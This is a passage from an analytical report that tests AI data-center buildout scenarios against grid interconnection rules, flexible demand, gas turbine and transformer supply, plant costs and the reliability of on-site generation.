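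SemiAnalysis expects less than 10 GW of new gas plants in both 2026 and 2027. The EIA reports that developers plan 6.3 GW for 2026, which fits that estimate. A third of the planned capacity comes from two plants, in Texas and Ohio.

SemiAnalysis's figure of 84 GW for 2030 is the number most open to doubt. It is four times the company's 2026 figure and would need far more chips and money than the IEA expects. If data centers grew by only 21 GW a year, the gap would be small by 2030, although factories, homes and electric vehicles also need a share of the new capacity.

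### What FERC has decided

In October 2025, the Energy Department asked FERC to write standard rules for connecting large customers to the interstate transmission system. The department proposed that grid operators study customers and power plants together, because a data center next to a new plant may need fewer new lines than either would alone. The rules would not cover most of Texas, whose grid is largely outside FERC's authority.

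FERC has mostly acted one grid at a time:

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | PJM must offer new kinds of transmission service to data centers that share a site with a power plant |
| April 2026 | FERC announces that it will act on the Energy Department's request |
| June 9, 2026 | FERC approves a fast track for power plants in PJM |
| June 18, 2026 | Grid operators must justify their rules for large customers or propose changes |
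| October 9, 2026 | FERC rejects most of PJM's plan for large customers |
| November 16, 2026 | Grid operators file new proposals |

PJM's fast track is small. It will take up to ten requests a year for two years, from plants of at least 250 MW that can open within three years (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects*). If PJM filled every place with a plant of the minimum size, it would gain 5 GW, most of it around 2029 or later.

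The June 18 order was the main response to the Energy Department. FERC told PJM that its rules appeared unfair because they lacked a clear process for large customers, didn't protect other customers from the cost of upgrades, and offered no service for customers willing to cut their use. It suggested defining a large customer as a new commercial or industrial site with a peak of at least 50 MW, connected at more than 69 kilovolts. The law firm Willkie notes in *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) that the orders don't create one national set of rules, and that this approach tends to produce fewer lawsuits than a general rule. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would write the solutions itself if the grid operators didn't (Howland, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*, 2026).

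PJM's answer included a plan to cut power to new data centers that didn't bring new generation with them. FERC rejected that plan in October because it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). PJM now proposes a single one-year study that covers both customers and power plants. Other grid operators concentrated on flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and clearer costs (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

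None of this will help a cluster due in 2027, because FERC still has to rule on the November proposals and the operators then need time to put them into practice. FERC said it didn't want to disrupt agreements already signed, so sites that have one will probably keep their terms. For other sites, the rules may change before the developer finishes applying.

### ERCOT's batch process

ERCOT used to study large customers one at a time. With hundreds of gigawatts waiting, each study depended on guesses about which earlier projects would open, and a single cancellation could make many later results useless. ERCOT is now moving to studying projects in batches, to determine how much of each batch's combined demand the grid can serve and which upgrades the batch needs. Most grid operators have already made the same change for power plants.

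Batch Zero, the first group, matters for a scenario because a Texas site outside it will have to wait for a later batch. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say the process also sets terms for sites that combine their own generators with a grid connection, so a developer can start on gas and take grid power when it is available. The timetable has been uncertain since August, when the governor ordered that projects be verified first.

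### Flexible demand

Grids are built to meet demand on a few very hot or very cold days. A customer willing to use less power on those days could connect without new plants or lines, which is the quickest way to make room for more clusters.

The best-known estimate comes from *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), a Duke University study by Tyler Norris and three colleagues. They used several years of hourly demand data for 22 grid areas, which cover about 95% of the country's peak demand. They assumed that each area could always supply as much as it had at its highest past summer and winter peaks, then calculated how much constant new demand each could add if the new customers cut back whenever the total would exceed those peaks.

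| Energy the new customers give up | New load the grid could serve | Equivalent hours at zero power, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 22 |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 44 |
| 1% | 126 GW | 88 |

Most of the cuts would be partial, so they would be spread over more hours than the last column shows. The 76 GW is more than the 50 GW that Dean forecast for all American AI at the end of 2027. But the hours are averages, and customers who connect last may get worse terms. If the first 76 GW still lost the equivalent of only 22 hours a year, the next 22 GW would lose about 120 and the final 28 GW about 240.

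The total is also spread around the country. Duke's researchers found that cuts of 0.5% would make room for about 18 GW in PJM, 15 GW in the Midwest and 10 GW in Texas, so no region could take a single cluster much larger than 18 GW.

As its authors acknowledged, the study didn't check whether power lines could deliver the electricity to a particular site or whether plants could adjust their output fast enough. It also assumed that plants would be available whenever they had been in the past. During PJM's unusually high plant outages in July 2026, flexible customers would have had to cut back more than the demand figures alone implied. Ordinary demand has also grown since then, using up some of the same spare capacity. The estimate is best read as an upper limit on what existing plants could support.

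Data centers can cut their power quickly, at least on a small scale. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, the software company Emerald AI reduced the power of a 256-chip cluster by 25% for three hours by slowing or pausing less urgent jobs. A cluster that size draws less than half a megawatt, and a 25% cut is much smaller than a grid operator might ask for in an emergency. It is still unclear how well this would work for a gigawatt-scale training run, in which thousands of chips have to stay synchronized.

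The cost of lost computing is a weaker objection. At Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 million a year per megawatt of IT power, a site with 1 GW of IT power costs $8.5 billion a year. Giving up 0.25% of its computing would waste about $21 million, and giving up 1% about $85 million, far less than the cost of opening a year late. Some companies have already lowered their reliability standards. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, many of Meta's own AI data centers aim for only 99% uptime, which allows 88 hours a year without power. Grid cuts would add to ordinary failures, however, and would tend to fall in the same few weeks of summer or winter.

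A larger problem is that most customers can't yet buy a flexible connection. PJM has to offer three kinds of service for data centers next to power plants, including temporary service that the grid can interrupt, and FERC largely upheld this in June, according to the National Law Review. The Southwest Power Pool, which covers the central plains, has a conditional service for large customers that FERC approved in 2026. But FERC's October decision on PJM shows that a grid operator can't simply impose power cuts on new data centers, so elsewhere much depends on the states and on what customers accept voluntarily. SemiAnalysis expects the largest developers to generate their own power instead, because that gives them more control over when they get it.

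### Checking a scenario's gigawatts

An auditor can combine these tests in six steps. The example is Aschenbrenner's 2028 cluster of 10 million H100e, which would need about 5.9 GW at the end of that year with realistic chips. For this example, the cluster is assumed to be in PJM.

1. Write down the facility power, the date and the region, and subtract any power that the site will generate for itself. Here that leaves 5.9 GW at the end of 2028.
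2. Look for a signed service agreement and a substation under construction. Without these, assume that the utility's date could slip by two years. A 2028 site that has neither by the end of 2026 will probably be late.
3. Work out the region's headroom from official figures for that year, and check whether the forecast already includes the site. PJM's auction for 2028/29 fell short by more than 6.5 GW. If the cluster isn't in the forecast, it would nearly double the shortfall.
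4. Add only the new plants that can open in time, at their accredited capacity. A plant that opens in December 2028 after the median wait of 4.8 years must have joined the queue in early 2024, so new requests will come too late. Even PJM's fast track mostly leads to 2029 or after.
5. Subtract the growth in everyone else's demand. PJM expects its peak to rise by about 5.3 GW a year, and its last auction added 3.8 GW of capacity, so there is nothing left over for the cluster.
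6. Check whether the site could connect on flexible terms. On Duke's estimate, PJM has room for 18 GW if new customers give up 0.5% of their energy, so 5.9 GW would fit. It would also use a third of that room, and PJM would need to offer a suitable service first.

The cluster therefore could not get its power as an ordinary PJM customer in 2028. It could do so with a flexible connection or its own generators, or if a developer has already signed for the power. Splitting the cluster among several regions would make each connection easier, but training would then have to run across distant sites.

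Checking a national total takes only the last four steps. Dean's 50 GW for American AI at the end of 2027 is 28 to 39 GW more than American AI had two years earlier. At 15 GW a year, the grid would add 30 GW of firm capacity over those two years, and AI would need nearly all of that or more. Correcting Dean's power per chip raises AI's increase to between 33 and 54 GW. The grid could supply that only if it used up its reserves and other customers' demand did not grow, so much of Dean's 50 GW would have to come from flexible connections or on-site generators.

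## Turbines, transformers and other equipment: lead times and factory output

Developers who can't get enough power from the grid can build their own gas plants, and grid operators who want to serve more data centers need gas plants too. Both buy turbines from the same few factories. Aschenbrenner recognized that turbine production would be harder to scale up than gas production, but he gave no figure. Turbine makers now publish enough about their orders and plans to make an estimate possible.

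### The equipment test

An auditor has to find out whether the equipment could arrive in time, and whether the factories could make enough of it. The date comes from a subtraction:

latest order date = date the power is needed − time on site after delivery − lead time

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the lead time for gas turbines at three to four years in mid-2026, compared with about 18 months historically. The time on site depends on the type. According to GE Vernova (2026), the American turbine maker, a heavy-duty turbine, the large kind that power stations use, can need another 18 months after it leaves the factory. An aeroderivative, a smaller machine based on a jet engine, can be running in about six. For heavy-duty turbines, that gives:

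| Power needed by | Turbines must ship by | Latest order date |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | Mid-2026 | Mid-2022 to mid-2023 |
| End of 2028 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2023 to mid-2024 |
| End of 2030 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 |
| End of 2032 | Mid-2031 | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 |

The table uses the mid-2026 lead time in every row. Customers who ordered in 2023 or 2024 had a shorter wait, so a plant due in 2028 may still be on time if its owner ordered then. The total of 4.5 to 5.5 years falls within the four to six years that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give for combined-cycle plants. They put the minimum for any new gas plant at about four years, up from about two.

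The quantity needs a second subtraction:

available output = factory output up to the last useful shipping date − what other buyers have booked

The developer also needs more turbine capacity than the cluster uses, because some turbines will be out of service at any time. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 paper from the think tank CSIS, reports that PJM counts gas plants at 78% of their nameplate capacity, so 1 GW of firm power requires 1.28 GW of turbines. The 78% figure allows for winter fuel shortages across a region, so a site with a reliable pipeline, or with customers who tolerate outages, could manage with less.

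The two subtractions partly measure the same thing, since most of a four-year lead time is spent waiting behind other buyers. The order date is the right test for a developer with no place in line, unless the developer is willing to buy someone else's place, in which case the right test is factory output.

### What the turbine makers have sold

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi of Japan make most of the world's large gas turbines. Their reported backlogs don't all include the same things. In August, Jaffe (2026), an energy writer for EUCI, listed 116 GW for GE Vernova, 69 GW for Siemens Energy and 35 GW for Mitsubishi. GE Vernova's figure combined 53 GW of firm orders with 63 GW of slot reservations, while Siemens Energy's covered only orders, so Siemens Energy had the larger firm backlog of the two.

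A slot reservation holds a place in the production schedule. GE Vernova (2026) said at a conference in March that customers often pay deposits of 20–25%, and that they may not yet have signed a construction contract or secured fuel. The company counts a reservation as an order only when the customer has a firm schedule, including pipelines and a construction company. Siemens Energy aims to turn reservations into orders within six to 12 months on average, according to S&P Global.

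| Maker | Firm orders, June 2026 | Orders and reservations | Output per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 53 GW | 122 GW in September, at least 130 GW expected by December | 20 GW now, 24 GW in 2028, 30 GW in 2030 |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW | 90–100 GW expected by September | About 24 GW (estimate) |
| Mitsubishi | 35 GW, large turbines only | – | About 13 GW (estimate) |

GE Vernova's September total comes from its October results (GE Vernova, 2026). The output estimates for Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi are inferred from their backlogs. Siemens Energy had about 60 GW of orders at the end of March, booked another 15 GW by the end of June and then had 69 GW, so it must have delivered about 6 GW in between. GE Vernova's and Siemens Energy's firm orders equal a little under three years of output at these rates. If the same is true of Mitsubishi, it makes about 13 GW a year, and the three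 companies together make about 57 GW a year.

That is the supply for the whole world. GE Vernova has about 100 customers in 26 countries, and data centers account for only about 20% of its contracted gigawatts. The company reports strong demand in Taiwan, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, so the turbines made in South Carolina may not all stay in the United States.

In July, GE Vernova expected that by the end of this year it would be mostly sold out through 2030 and would have sold more than half of its 2031 output. It expects to have at least 130 GW under contract, while its planned output from 2027 to 2030 is 101 GW, assuming 27 GW in 2029, halfway between its targets for 2028 and 2030. A new customer for its largest turbines would probably get them in 2031 and have them running in 2032 or 2033, a longer wait than the general estimate of three to four years. Siemens Energy had more room. In June,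 it was booked until fiscal 2028, and its production slots for 2029 and 2030 were filling quickly.

### Transformers and breakers

Lead times for generator step-up transformers, which connect a power plant to the grid, have also lengthened from about 18 months to three to four years, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. A developer who buys a turbine on the resale market and then orders a new transformer may therefore save no time. The auditor should run the order-date test separately for each item and use the latest resulting date.

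Data centers that draw from the grid also wait for large transformers and high-voltage breakers, the switches that cut off the current when something fails. When a utility postpones a connection from 2027 to 2029 because it can't get this equipment, that two-year delay is not the lead time for a breaker, so an auditor should ask for the delivery date in the purchase contract.

Manufacturers are expanding here too, but more slowly. In 2025, GE Vernova shipped about 9,000 units of air-insulated switchgear, the product family that includes many high-voltage breakers. The company plans about 10,500 for 2026, a rise of 17%, and has about $5 billion in orders for such equipment. Siemens Energy approved investments of up to €2 billion in its 2025 fiscal year, including €220 million for a transformer factory in Nuremberg and money for existing sites in the United States.

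Some of the new supply for American buyers comes from redirecting the output of existing factories. GE Vernova recently took full ownership of the transformer maker Prolec, and in the first half of 2026 it booked $800 million of American transformer orders that its factories in other countries will fill. In October it agreed to buy Trench Group, which makes bushings, the insulated parts that carry a conductor through a transformer's casing. The acquisition would give GE Vernova more control over a scarce part, but it would not increase the world's supply of bushings unless production were also expanded.

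### Why factories expand slowly

Turbine makers have been through a boom like this before. American companies built over 220 GW of gas plants between 2001 and 2005, according to CSIS, or about 44 GW a year. Turbine makers expanded their factories to keep up, then demand collapsed. According to *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, the resulting overcapacity almost bankrupted them. At ordinary profit margins, a new turbine factory pays off only if high demand lasts 10 to 30 years.

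That history has shaped how GE Vernova is expanding. It is adding about 400 machines inside its existing buildings by the end of 2026 and plans to add more to reach an output of 30 GW a year. It pays for them with customers' deposits. It started hiring workers more than a year before it needed them so that they could train beside experienced staff. Its suppliers also have to keep up, and the castings and forgings for the higher output of 2028 will arrive in 2027.

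If orders fall, the company can use the extra factory capacity for repairs. About 130 of its largest turbines, the HA models, are running today, and 325 are either commissioned or under contract. Each needs a major overhaul about every four years, so the factories will have far more repair work by the mid-2030s. This makes expansion less risky than it was in 2000.

Turbine output was about 3 GW a quarter in early 2026, is planned to rise to 5 GW from the third quarter, and should reach 7.5 GW a quarter in 2030. This is growth of about 26% a year over four years, while the largest AI site has been growing 2.3-fold a year. Turbine factories could keep up with AI demand for a while only because AI starts as a small part of their market.

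### What a gas plant costs and how long it takes

Aschenbrenner assumed that a combined-cycle plant would cost less than $1,000 per kilowatt and take about two years. Two years was close to the historical norm, and construction itself hasn't necessarily slowed, since CSIS says it can take as little as a year. But CSIS also warned in 2025 that a plant with a turbine ordered at that time was unlikely to run before 2030.

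The cost has risen even more clearly. Utility Dive reported in October 2025 that Scott Strazik, GE Vernova's chief executive, accepted a figure of $2,500 per kilowatt for American gas turbine orders. The figure almost certainly covers the whole plant, because the turbine makers' expected sales in *Thoughts on the AI buildout* work out to only about $1,000 per kilowatt.

Prices have risen since. The Russian trade site ServerNews reports in *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026) that GE Vernova's average price per kilowatt will be nearly 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025. Part of the increase reflects a change in what customers buy, since aeroderivatives and complete combined-cycle sets cost more per kilowatt than heavy-duty turbines alone. If the turbine accounted for $1,000 of the $2,500 and its price rose by half, the plant would now cost about $3,000.

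| | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per kilowatt | Under $1,000 | $2,500–3,000 |
| 100 GW of plants | $100 billion | $250–300 billion |
| The same, with spare capacity (128 GW) | Not included | $320–385 billion |
| Time for a combined-cycle plant | About 2 years | 4–6 years |

His cost estimate was therefore too low by a factor of about three, or nearly four with spare capacity. Even so, the gas plants would add only 6–13% to the cost of the cluster.

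### The case that buyers can pay for speed

Because power is such a small part of the cost, some people expect the equipment shortage to solve itself. The fullest version of the argument is in *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote with Dean. It runs as follows:

1. Chips make up 60–70% of a data center's cost and lose their value in about three years. Power generation is only about 7%. A company that has bought the chips loses far more from a month's delay than from an expensive turbine.
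2. The three big turbine makers expected about $100 billion from gas turbines over five years, for about 100 GW. (GE Vernova alone now plans to make that much in four.) Their combined capital spending, on all their businesses, was around $5 billion a year.
3. If AI companies paid $200 billion for the same turbines, the extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of that capital spending.
4. The makers hesitate because they fear that demand will vanish before a new factory has paid for itself. A couple of years of very high profits would remove that risk.

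Patel and Dean make the same argument about most other data center components, and about chip factories, where the financial imbalance is even greater. Nvidia's 2025 earnings alone could have paid for the last three years of capital spending at TSMC, which makes its chips.

Current figures support the first step. A site with 1 GW of IT power costs $8.5 billion a year on Epoch AI's estimate, mostly for chips. The gas plant for it, at $2,500 per kilowatt and a PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, costs $3.0 to $3.5 billion. Paying double for the plant would cost as much as four to five months of idle chips, so it would be worth it to open half a year sooner. (A developer who has not yet bought the chips avoids that cost, but loses the revenue.)

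The makers have also responded to demand more than they expected to. In October 2025, Strazik saw no case for making more than 20 GW of turbines a year. By December, GE Vernova (2025) was looking for more output from its two existing gas turbine factories, and in July 2026 it announced the target of 30 GW. The planned maximum rose by half in nine months, while prices climbed and deposits came in. Buyers have also turned to other suppliers. ServerNews has reported that South Korea's Doosan Enerbility overtook Siemens Energy in American gas turbine orders, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found that makers of small engines and fuel cells got around the turbine shortage much more easily than many people had feared.

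But GE Vernova will make 20 GW of turbines in 2027, the same amount it planned a year ago, and it won't reach 30 GW until 2030. Turbines need 18 months on site before they start running, so most of the added ones will start in 2031 and 2032.

It is also unclear whether more money would speed this up, because GE Vernova already has more than it spends on expansion. In the first half of 2026 it had about $10 billion of free cash flow, spent $1.4 billion on research and capital projects combined, and returned about $4 billion to shareholders. In October it doubled its share buyback program to $20 billion. Strazik said in July that heavy-duty supply and demand looked balanced for the next five to six years, so he has little reason to build a new factory. A customer who committed to buying turbines well into the 2030s might change his mind, but that is a much larger commitment than paying a high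 price for a few years.

A developer willing to pay a high price can still get turbines sooner by persuading another customer to give up its place in the queue. This makes the argument much stronger for a single cluster than for the country. About 80% of GE Vernova's contracted gigawatts are for utilities and other traditional customers, and a turbine that goes to a data center instead of a utility leaves the grid with less firm capacity.

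Patel and Dean suspected that labor might be the tightest limit. OpenAI's Abilene site had over 5,000 workers for 1.2 GW, and at that ratio 100 GW would require about 417,000. The United States has about 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers, so that isn't impossible, and high pay could attract workers from other projects. Power plants compete for the same workers. Strazik described customers using aeroderivatives as a stopgap while they try to book construction companies for the early 2030s. Permits can also delay a plant that has already ordered its turbines. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found that in PJM, permitting caused 29% of changes to project milestones between January 2023 and January 2026, and supply-chain delays caused 23%.

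### Have orders peaked?

If buyers have ordered more turbines than they can use, the shortage could ease without new factories. In 2026, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues noticed a surge in turbines for resale, and they had already warned that orders might reach a temporary peak. Buyers can reserve a turbine without a construction contract, so some will fail to get a permit, a pipeline or a customer and will sell their place to someone who has all three.

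GE Vernova's own numbers give the warning some support. The company signed 20 GW of new agreements in the second quarter of 2026 and 52 GW in the first nine months. Its total under contract rose by only 6 GW in the third quarter. If it shipped 5 GW in that quarter, as planned, it signed about 11 GW:

| Quarter | New orders and reservations |
|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 8 GW |
| Q2 2025 | 9 GW |
| Q3 2025 | 12 GW |
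| Q4 2025 | Low 20s (company's forecast in December) |
| Q1 2026 | About 21 GW (implied) |
| Q2 2026 | 20 GW |
| Q3 2026 | About 11 GW (implied) |

One quarter is weak evidence of a slowdown, and the long wait for turbines may explain it. Most places through 2030 are gone, so new customers have to commit five or six years ahead, and Strazik said in July that he needed more time to judge when they would sign for 2032. The company has since raised its year-end forecast from 125 GW to 130 GW. Siemens Energy told S&P Global that it saw no slowdown and that supply was the limit. Its gas business then had another record quarter, according to tEDmag's *Siemens Energy achieves record orders, revenue, profitability*.

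Even orders of 11 GW a quarter are more than twice what GE Vernova ships, so its backlog is still growing. A peak in orders would shorten the wait for turbines in the 2030s, but it would do little for a scenario set in 2028 unless customers give up their places in the queue. The resale market therefore matters more to an auditor than the order totals, because a resold turbine can arrive years before a new one. But resale doesn't increase factory output, so an auditor who counts a resold turbine toward a cluster has to subtract it from the supply of whoever was going to use it.

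### Example: 10 GW by the end of 2028

Suppose a developer orders the equipment today, in December 2026, for a 10 GW cluster powered entirely by gas. The power plant needs about 12.8 GW of turbines, and the developer has 24 months.

| Equipment | Delivery | Running |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy-duty turbine, typical lead time | End of 2029 to end of 2030 | Mid-2031 to mid-2032 |
| Heavy-duty turbine, GE Vernova's 2031 output | 2031 | Mid-2032 to mid-2033 |
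| Step-up transformer | End of 2029 to end of 2030 | After the turbine it serves |
| Aeroderivative | End of 2027 to end of 2028 | Mid-2028 to mid-2029 |

The last row is the least certain because it relies on a remark by Strazik about aeroderivatives shipping perhaps 24 months before heavy-duty turbines. Heavy-duty turbines miss the deadline by at least two and a half years. The latest order date was June 2024, the month Aschenbrenner published his essays.

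Aeroderivative turbines could arrive in time, but there aren't enough of them. Each produces up to about 50 MW, so the plant would need more than 250. GE Vernova shipped 16 in the second quarter of 2026. If aeroderivative shipments rise in line with the company's total output, to about 27 a quarter, it will ship about 160 by the middle of 2028, or 8 GW. That would be too few even if the developer bought them all.

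The only remaining way to get heavy-duty turbines is to buy other customers' places in the queue, and the turbines have to leave the factory by the middle of 2027. GE Vernova plans to make 10 GW in the first half of that year and the three companies together about 28 GW, so the cluster would take 45% of the world's supply. With realistic chips, Aschenbrenner's 2028 cluster needs 5.9 GW instead of 10, which lowers the share to 27%. No developer could collect that many turbines in six months without other customers noticing, so such a project would need to have its turbines under contract by now. For the planned 10 GW campus in Ohio, with its 9.2 GW of gas plants, the delivery dates in its turbine contracts are better evidence of its timing than the announced opening date.

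### Example: 100 GW by the end of 2030

This time the developer has four years and needs about 128 GW of turbines. A heavy-duty turbine ordered today would start running between mid-2031 and mid-2032, so the cluster would be 6 to 18 months late. The developer might close a six-month gap by paying a premium or speeding up work on site.

Getting enough turbines is a much harder problem. Heavy-duty turbines have to ship by mid-2029 to be running by the end of 2030. GE Vernova plans to make about 57 GW of them from January 2027 to mid-2029. If its two rivals expand at the same rate, the three companies will make about 164 GW in that period, and this one cluster would need 78% of it. If data centers get 20% of the total, as they do at GE Vernova, data centers worldwide would receive about 33 GW, enough for 26 GW of firm power.

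| Cluster and date | Turbines needed | Share of the three makers' output |
|---|---|---|
| 100 GW, end of 2030 | 128 GW | 78% |
| 33 GW, end of 2030 | 42 GW | 26% |
| 100 GW, end of 2032 | 128 GW | 39% |

Aschenbrenner's cluster of 100 million H100e would need 33 GW with the chip efficiency expected in 2030. Even that would take more turbines than all data centers would get at their current share of turbine output. Building the full 100 GW cluster by 2032 instead of 2030 would halve the share of output it needs, because there would be two more years of production and the factories will be larger by then.

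Gas plants planned in the United States would not supply enough power for a 100 GW cluster. In 2025, CSIS reported that nearly 30 GW of new gas plants would open by 2030 according to EIA data, and that more than 70 GW was possible according to a broader S&P survey. The developer of a 100 GW cluster would have to buy every turbine intended for those plants and then find at least 58 GW more.

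## Generating power on site

A developer who can't wait for a grid connection can put generators next to the data center, on its own side of the utility's meter. An auditor then needs to know how much of the site's load those generators can carry, when they will be able to carry it, and how much power the site still needs from the grid.

### How a site can connect

Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, describe four arrangements:

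- **Grid-supplied:** the grid powers the site, and the site's own generators run only in an outage.
- **Grid-parallel:** the grid and the on-site generators can both supply the site at the same time.
- **Export-only:** the on-site plant powers the site, and the grid connection can carry surplus power out but not in.
- **Off-grid:** the site has no working grid connection.

Developers use these terms loosely. They often call an export-only site off-grid, but its plant is still electrically tied to the grid, which helps keep the plant's frequency steady. A connected site is "islanded" when it has opened its breaker and is temporarily running on its own generators.

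Grid-parallel sites differ most from each other. Holbrook and colleagues give three versions of a 1,000 MW data center:

| On-site generation | Most it may import | If every on-site generator stops |
|---|---|---|
| 250 MW | 1,000 MW | The grid carries the full load |
| 1,200 MW | 1,000 MW | The grid carries the full load |
| 1,200 MW | 250 MW | The site must cut 750 MW |

The import limit matters most for the headroom test in the previous sections, because planners have to be ready to supply the site up to that limit unless it has agreed to interruptions. The 1,200 MW plant with a full-sized connection therefore greatly reduces the energy drawn from the grid but hardly reduces the firm capacity the grid needs.

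A developer can also build beside a power plant that already supplies the public. In May 2026, Texas regulators approved such a deal between a 1,099 MW gas plant and a 760 MW data center in Freestone County. The deal adds nothing to the state's power supply. Regulators had approved two such deals by then, and ERCOT says the data centers in both must cut their use or switch to backup power within 30 minutes when it needs the plants' output.

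### Generators as a bridge

Many sites use their own generators only until the utility delivers a connection. xAI did this at Colossus 1 in Memphis. OpenAI's Abilene campus has ten gas turbines totaling 360 MW, according to *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, an earlier SemiAnalysis report by Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025). They estimate that opening 200 MW six months early brings a company that rents out the computing $1 to $1.2 billion in extra revenue.

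A bridge plant can also be simpler than a permanent one. Large training clusters already have frequent chip failures, so the developer can accept some power cuts and leave out spare generators. Once the grid connection arrives, the turbines become the backup, and the site needs no diesel generators. Fast-starting machines suit this backup role best.

Bridge power lets a site open earlier, but it doesn't reduce the power the site will eventually need from the grid. If the utility connects the site late, the generators have to run for longer than planned, which can be a problem when their permit covers only temporary use.

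### Comparing the equipment

Pandey and colleagues collected most of the figures below in December 2025, and prices and waiting times were rising. Installation comes on top of the wait for turbines:

| Equipment | Size of one unit | Wait for a new order | Cost per kW | Efficiency | Start to full power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large combined-cycle plant | About 400 MW per gas turbine | 4–6 years, including construction | $2,500–3,000 | Over 60% | 30 minutes or more |
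| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–60 MW | 18–36 months | $1,700–2,000 | 33–40% | 5–10 minutes |
| Industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | 12–36 months | $1,500–1,800 | 33–40% | About 20 minutes |
| Gas engine | 0.5–20 MW | 15–24 months | $1,700–2,000 | About 40% | About 10 minutes |
| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | Weeks to install after delivery | $3,000–4,000 | 49–57% | Not published |

The smaller turbines' efficiency figures follow from Pandey and colleagues' estimate that combined-cycle plants are 50–80% more efficient. The engine figure comes from one Texas site's gas contract.

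Large turbines burn the least fuel, but new customers face a wait into the next decade. Aeroderivative turbines take only two to four weeks to install. Truck-mounted turbines are faster still because developers can rent existing units, but the rental fleet is limited. Gas engines need far fewer exotic alloys than turbines, so more companies can make them. Holbrook and colleagues counted 22 manufacturers with off-grid data center orders of several hundred megawatts, up from 12 a year earlier. The largest engines are heavy and can take ten months to install.

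Fuel cells make electricity from natural gas by a chemical reaction, without burning it. They emit carbon dioxide but very little nitrogen oxide (NOx), the main ingredient of smog, so air permits are much easier to get. They cost about twice as much per kilowatt as engines, and their cell stacks wear out after five or six years. The main supplier, Bloom Energy, said it could be making 2 GW of fuel cells a year by the end of 2026.

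Solar panels with batteries need no fuel or air permit for combustion. The builder Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials have run a small data center in Nevada this way since June 2025, with 12 MW of panels, 63 MWh of used car batteries and the grid as backup. Crusoe reported 99.2% availability over seven months. If the panels performed like those at large American solar plants, they would produce about 2.6 MW on average, and the batteries could supply that much for 24 hours. At the same ratios, a 1 GW site would need about 4.5 GW of panels and 24 GWh of batteries, and it would still need the grid during long cloudy spells.

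New nuclear plants won't help power a cluster due this decade. Pandey and colleagues expect on-site nuclear and geothermal projects to add little new power within about three years. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data center companies have conditional deals for 45 GW of small reactors, up from 25 GW at the end of 2024. These deals commit the buyers only if the reactors get built.

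### Why off-grid plants need spare units

The American grid has delivered power about 99.93% of the time over the past ten years, which leaves about six hours a year without it. A single plant has to match that with its own spares. Engineers describe a plant that can lose one unit and still carry the load as N+1. With one more unit out for maintenance, it is N+1+1. If units fail independently and each works a fraction *a* of the time, the chance that at least *m* of *n* units are working is:

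P = sum, for k from m to n, of C(n, k) × a^k × (1 − a)^(n − k)

The first two plants below are Pandey and colleagues' examples for a 200 MW site. The others would use large turbines. The last column assumes that every unit works 95% of the time, which is an illustrative figure:

| Plant | Load | Units needed | Capacity above load | Chance of enough power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 engines of 11 MW | 200 MW | 19 | 43% | Over 99.99% |
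| 9 turbines of 30 MW | 200 MW | 7 | 35% | 99.2% |
| 4 turbines of 400 MW | 1,000 MW | 3 | 60% | 98.6% |
| 5 turbines of 400 MW | 1,000 MW | 3 | 100% | 99.9% |

Small units need less spare capacity for the same reliability. A plant made of large turbines needs twice as much capacity as its load to come close to the grid's reliability, and the extra capacity cancels much of its fuel advantage. Some developers therefore use large turbines for the steady load and small machines or a grid connection as backup.

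The formula leaves out anything that stops every unit at once, such as a broken pipeline. It also counts any shortfall as a failure. When the site with nine turbines is down to six, it is only 20 MW short, and a training cluster could slow down by a tenth instead of stopping. The IEA estimates that an on-site gas plant has to be 30–70% larger than the demand it serves.

### How load swings strain generators

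Chips on a training job work in step, so their power use rises and falls together. The IEA reports repeated swings of more than half of the servers' rated capacity within a second. On a large grid, thousands of spinning generators absorb such a jump. An island has only its own. Before any control system reacts, the frequency changes at a rate of:

Hz per second = 60 × power imbalance ÷ (2 × H × total generator capacity)

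H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning parts could supply the generators' full output. Suppose H is 3 seconds. If the load on a 1 GW island jumps by 500 MW, the frequency falls by 5 Hz per second. On the Texas grid, which has at least 91 GW of generators running at peak demand, the same jump lowers the frequency by about 0.05 Hz per second. A change of a few hertz is enough to trip breakers and shut equipment down.

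Swings in load also damage the machines. At Colossus 1, the load fluctuated by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which can twist a turbine's shaft back and forth and shorten its life. xAI installed 150 MW of Tesla batteries to smooth the load. A sudden drop in load can also raise emissions, because modern turbines burn cleanly only above about half of their rated output.

Developers add equipment to absorb the swings. Flywheels can supply power for 5 to 30 seconds, and synchronous condensers, which are generators spinning without fuel, add inertia for a few seconds. Batteries react fastest. The chief financial officer of Liberty Energy, an on-site power supplier, said its data center clients install, on average, battery capacity equal to half their gas capacity. That is about what a swing of half the load would require.

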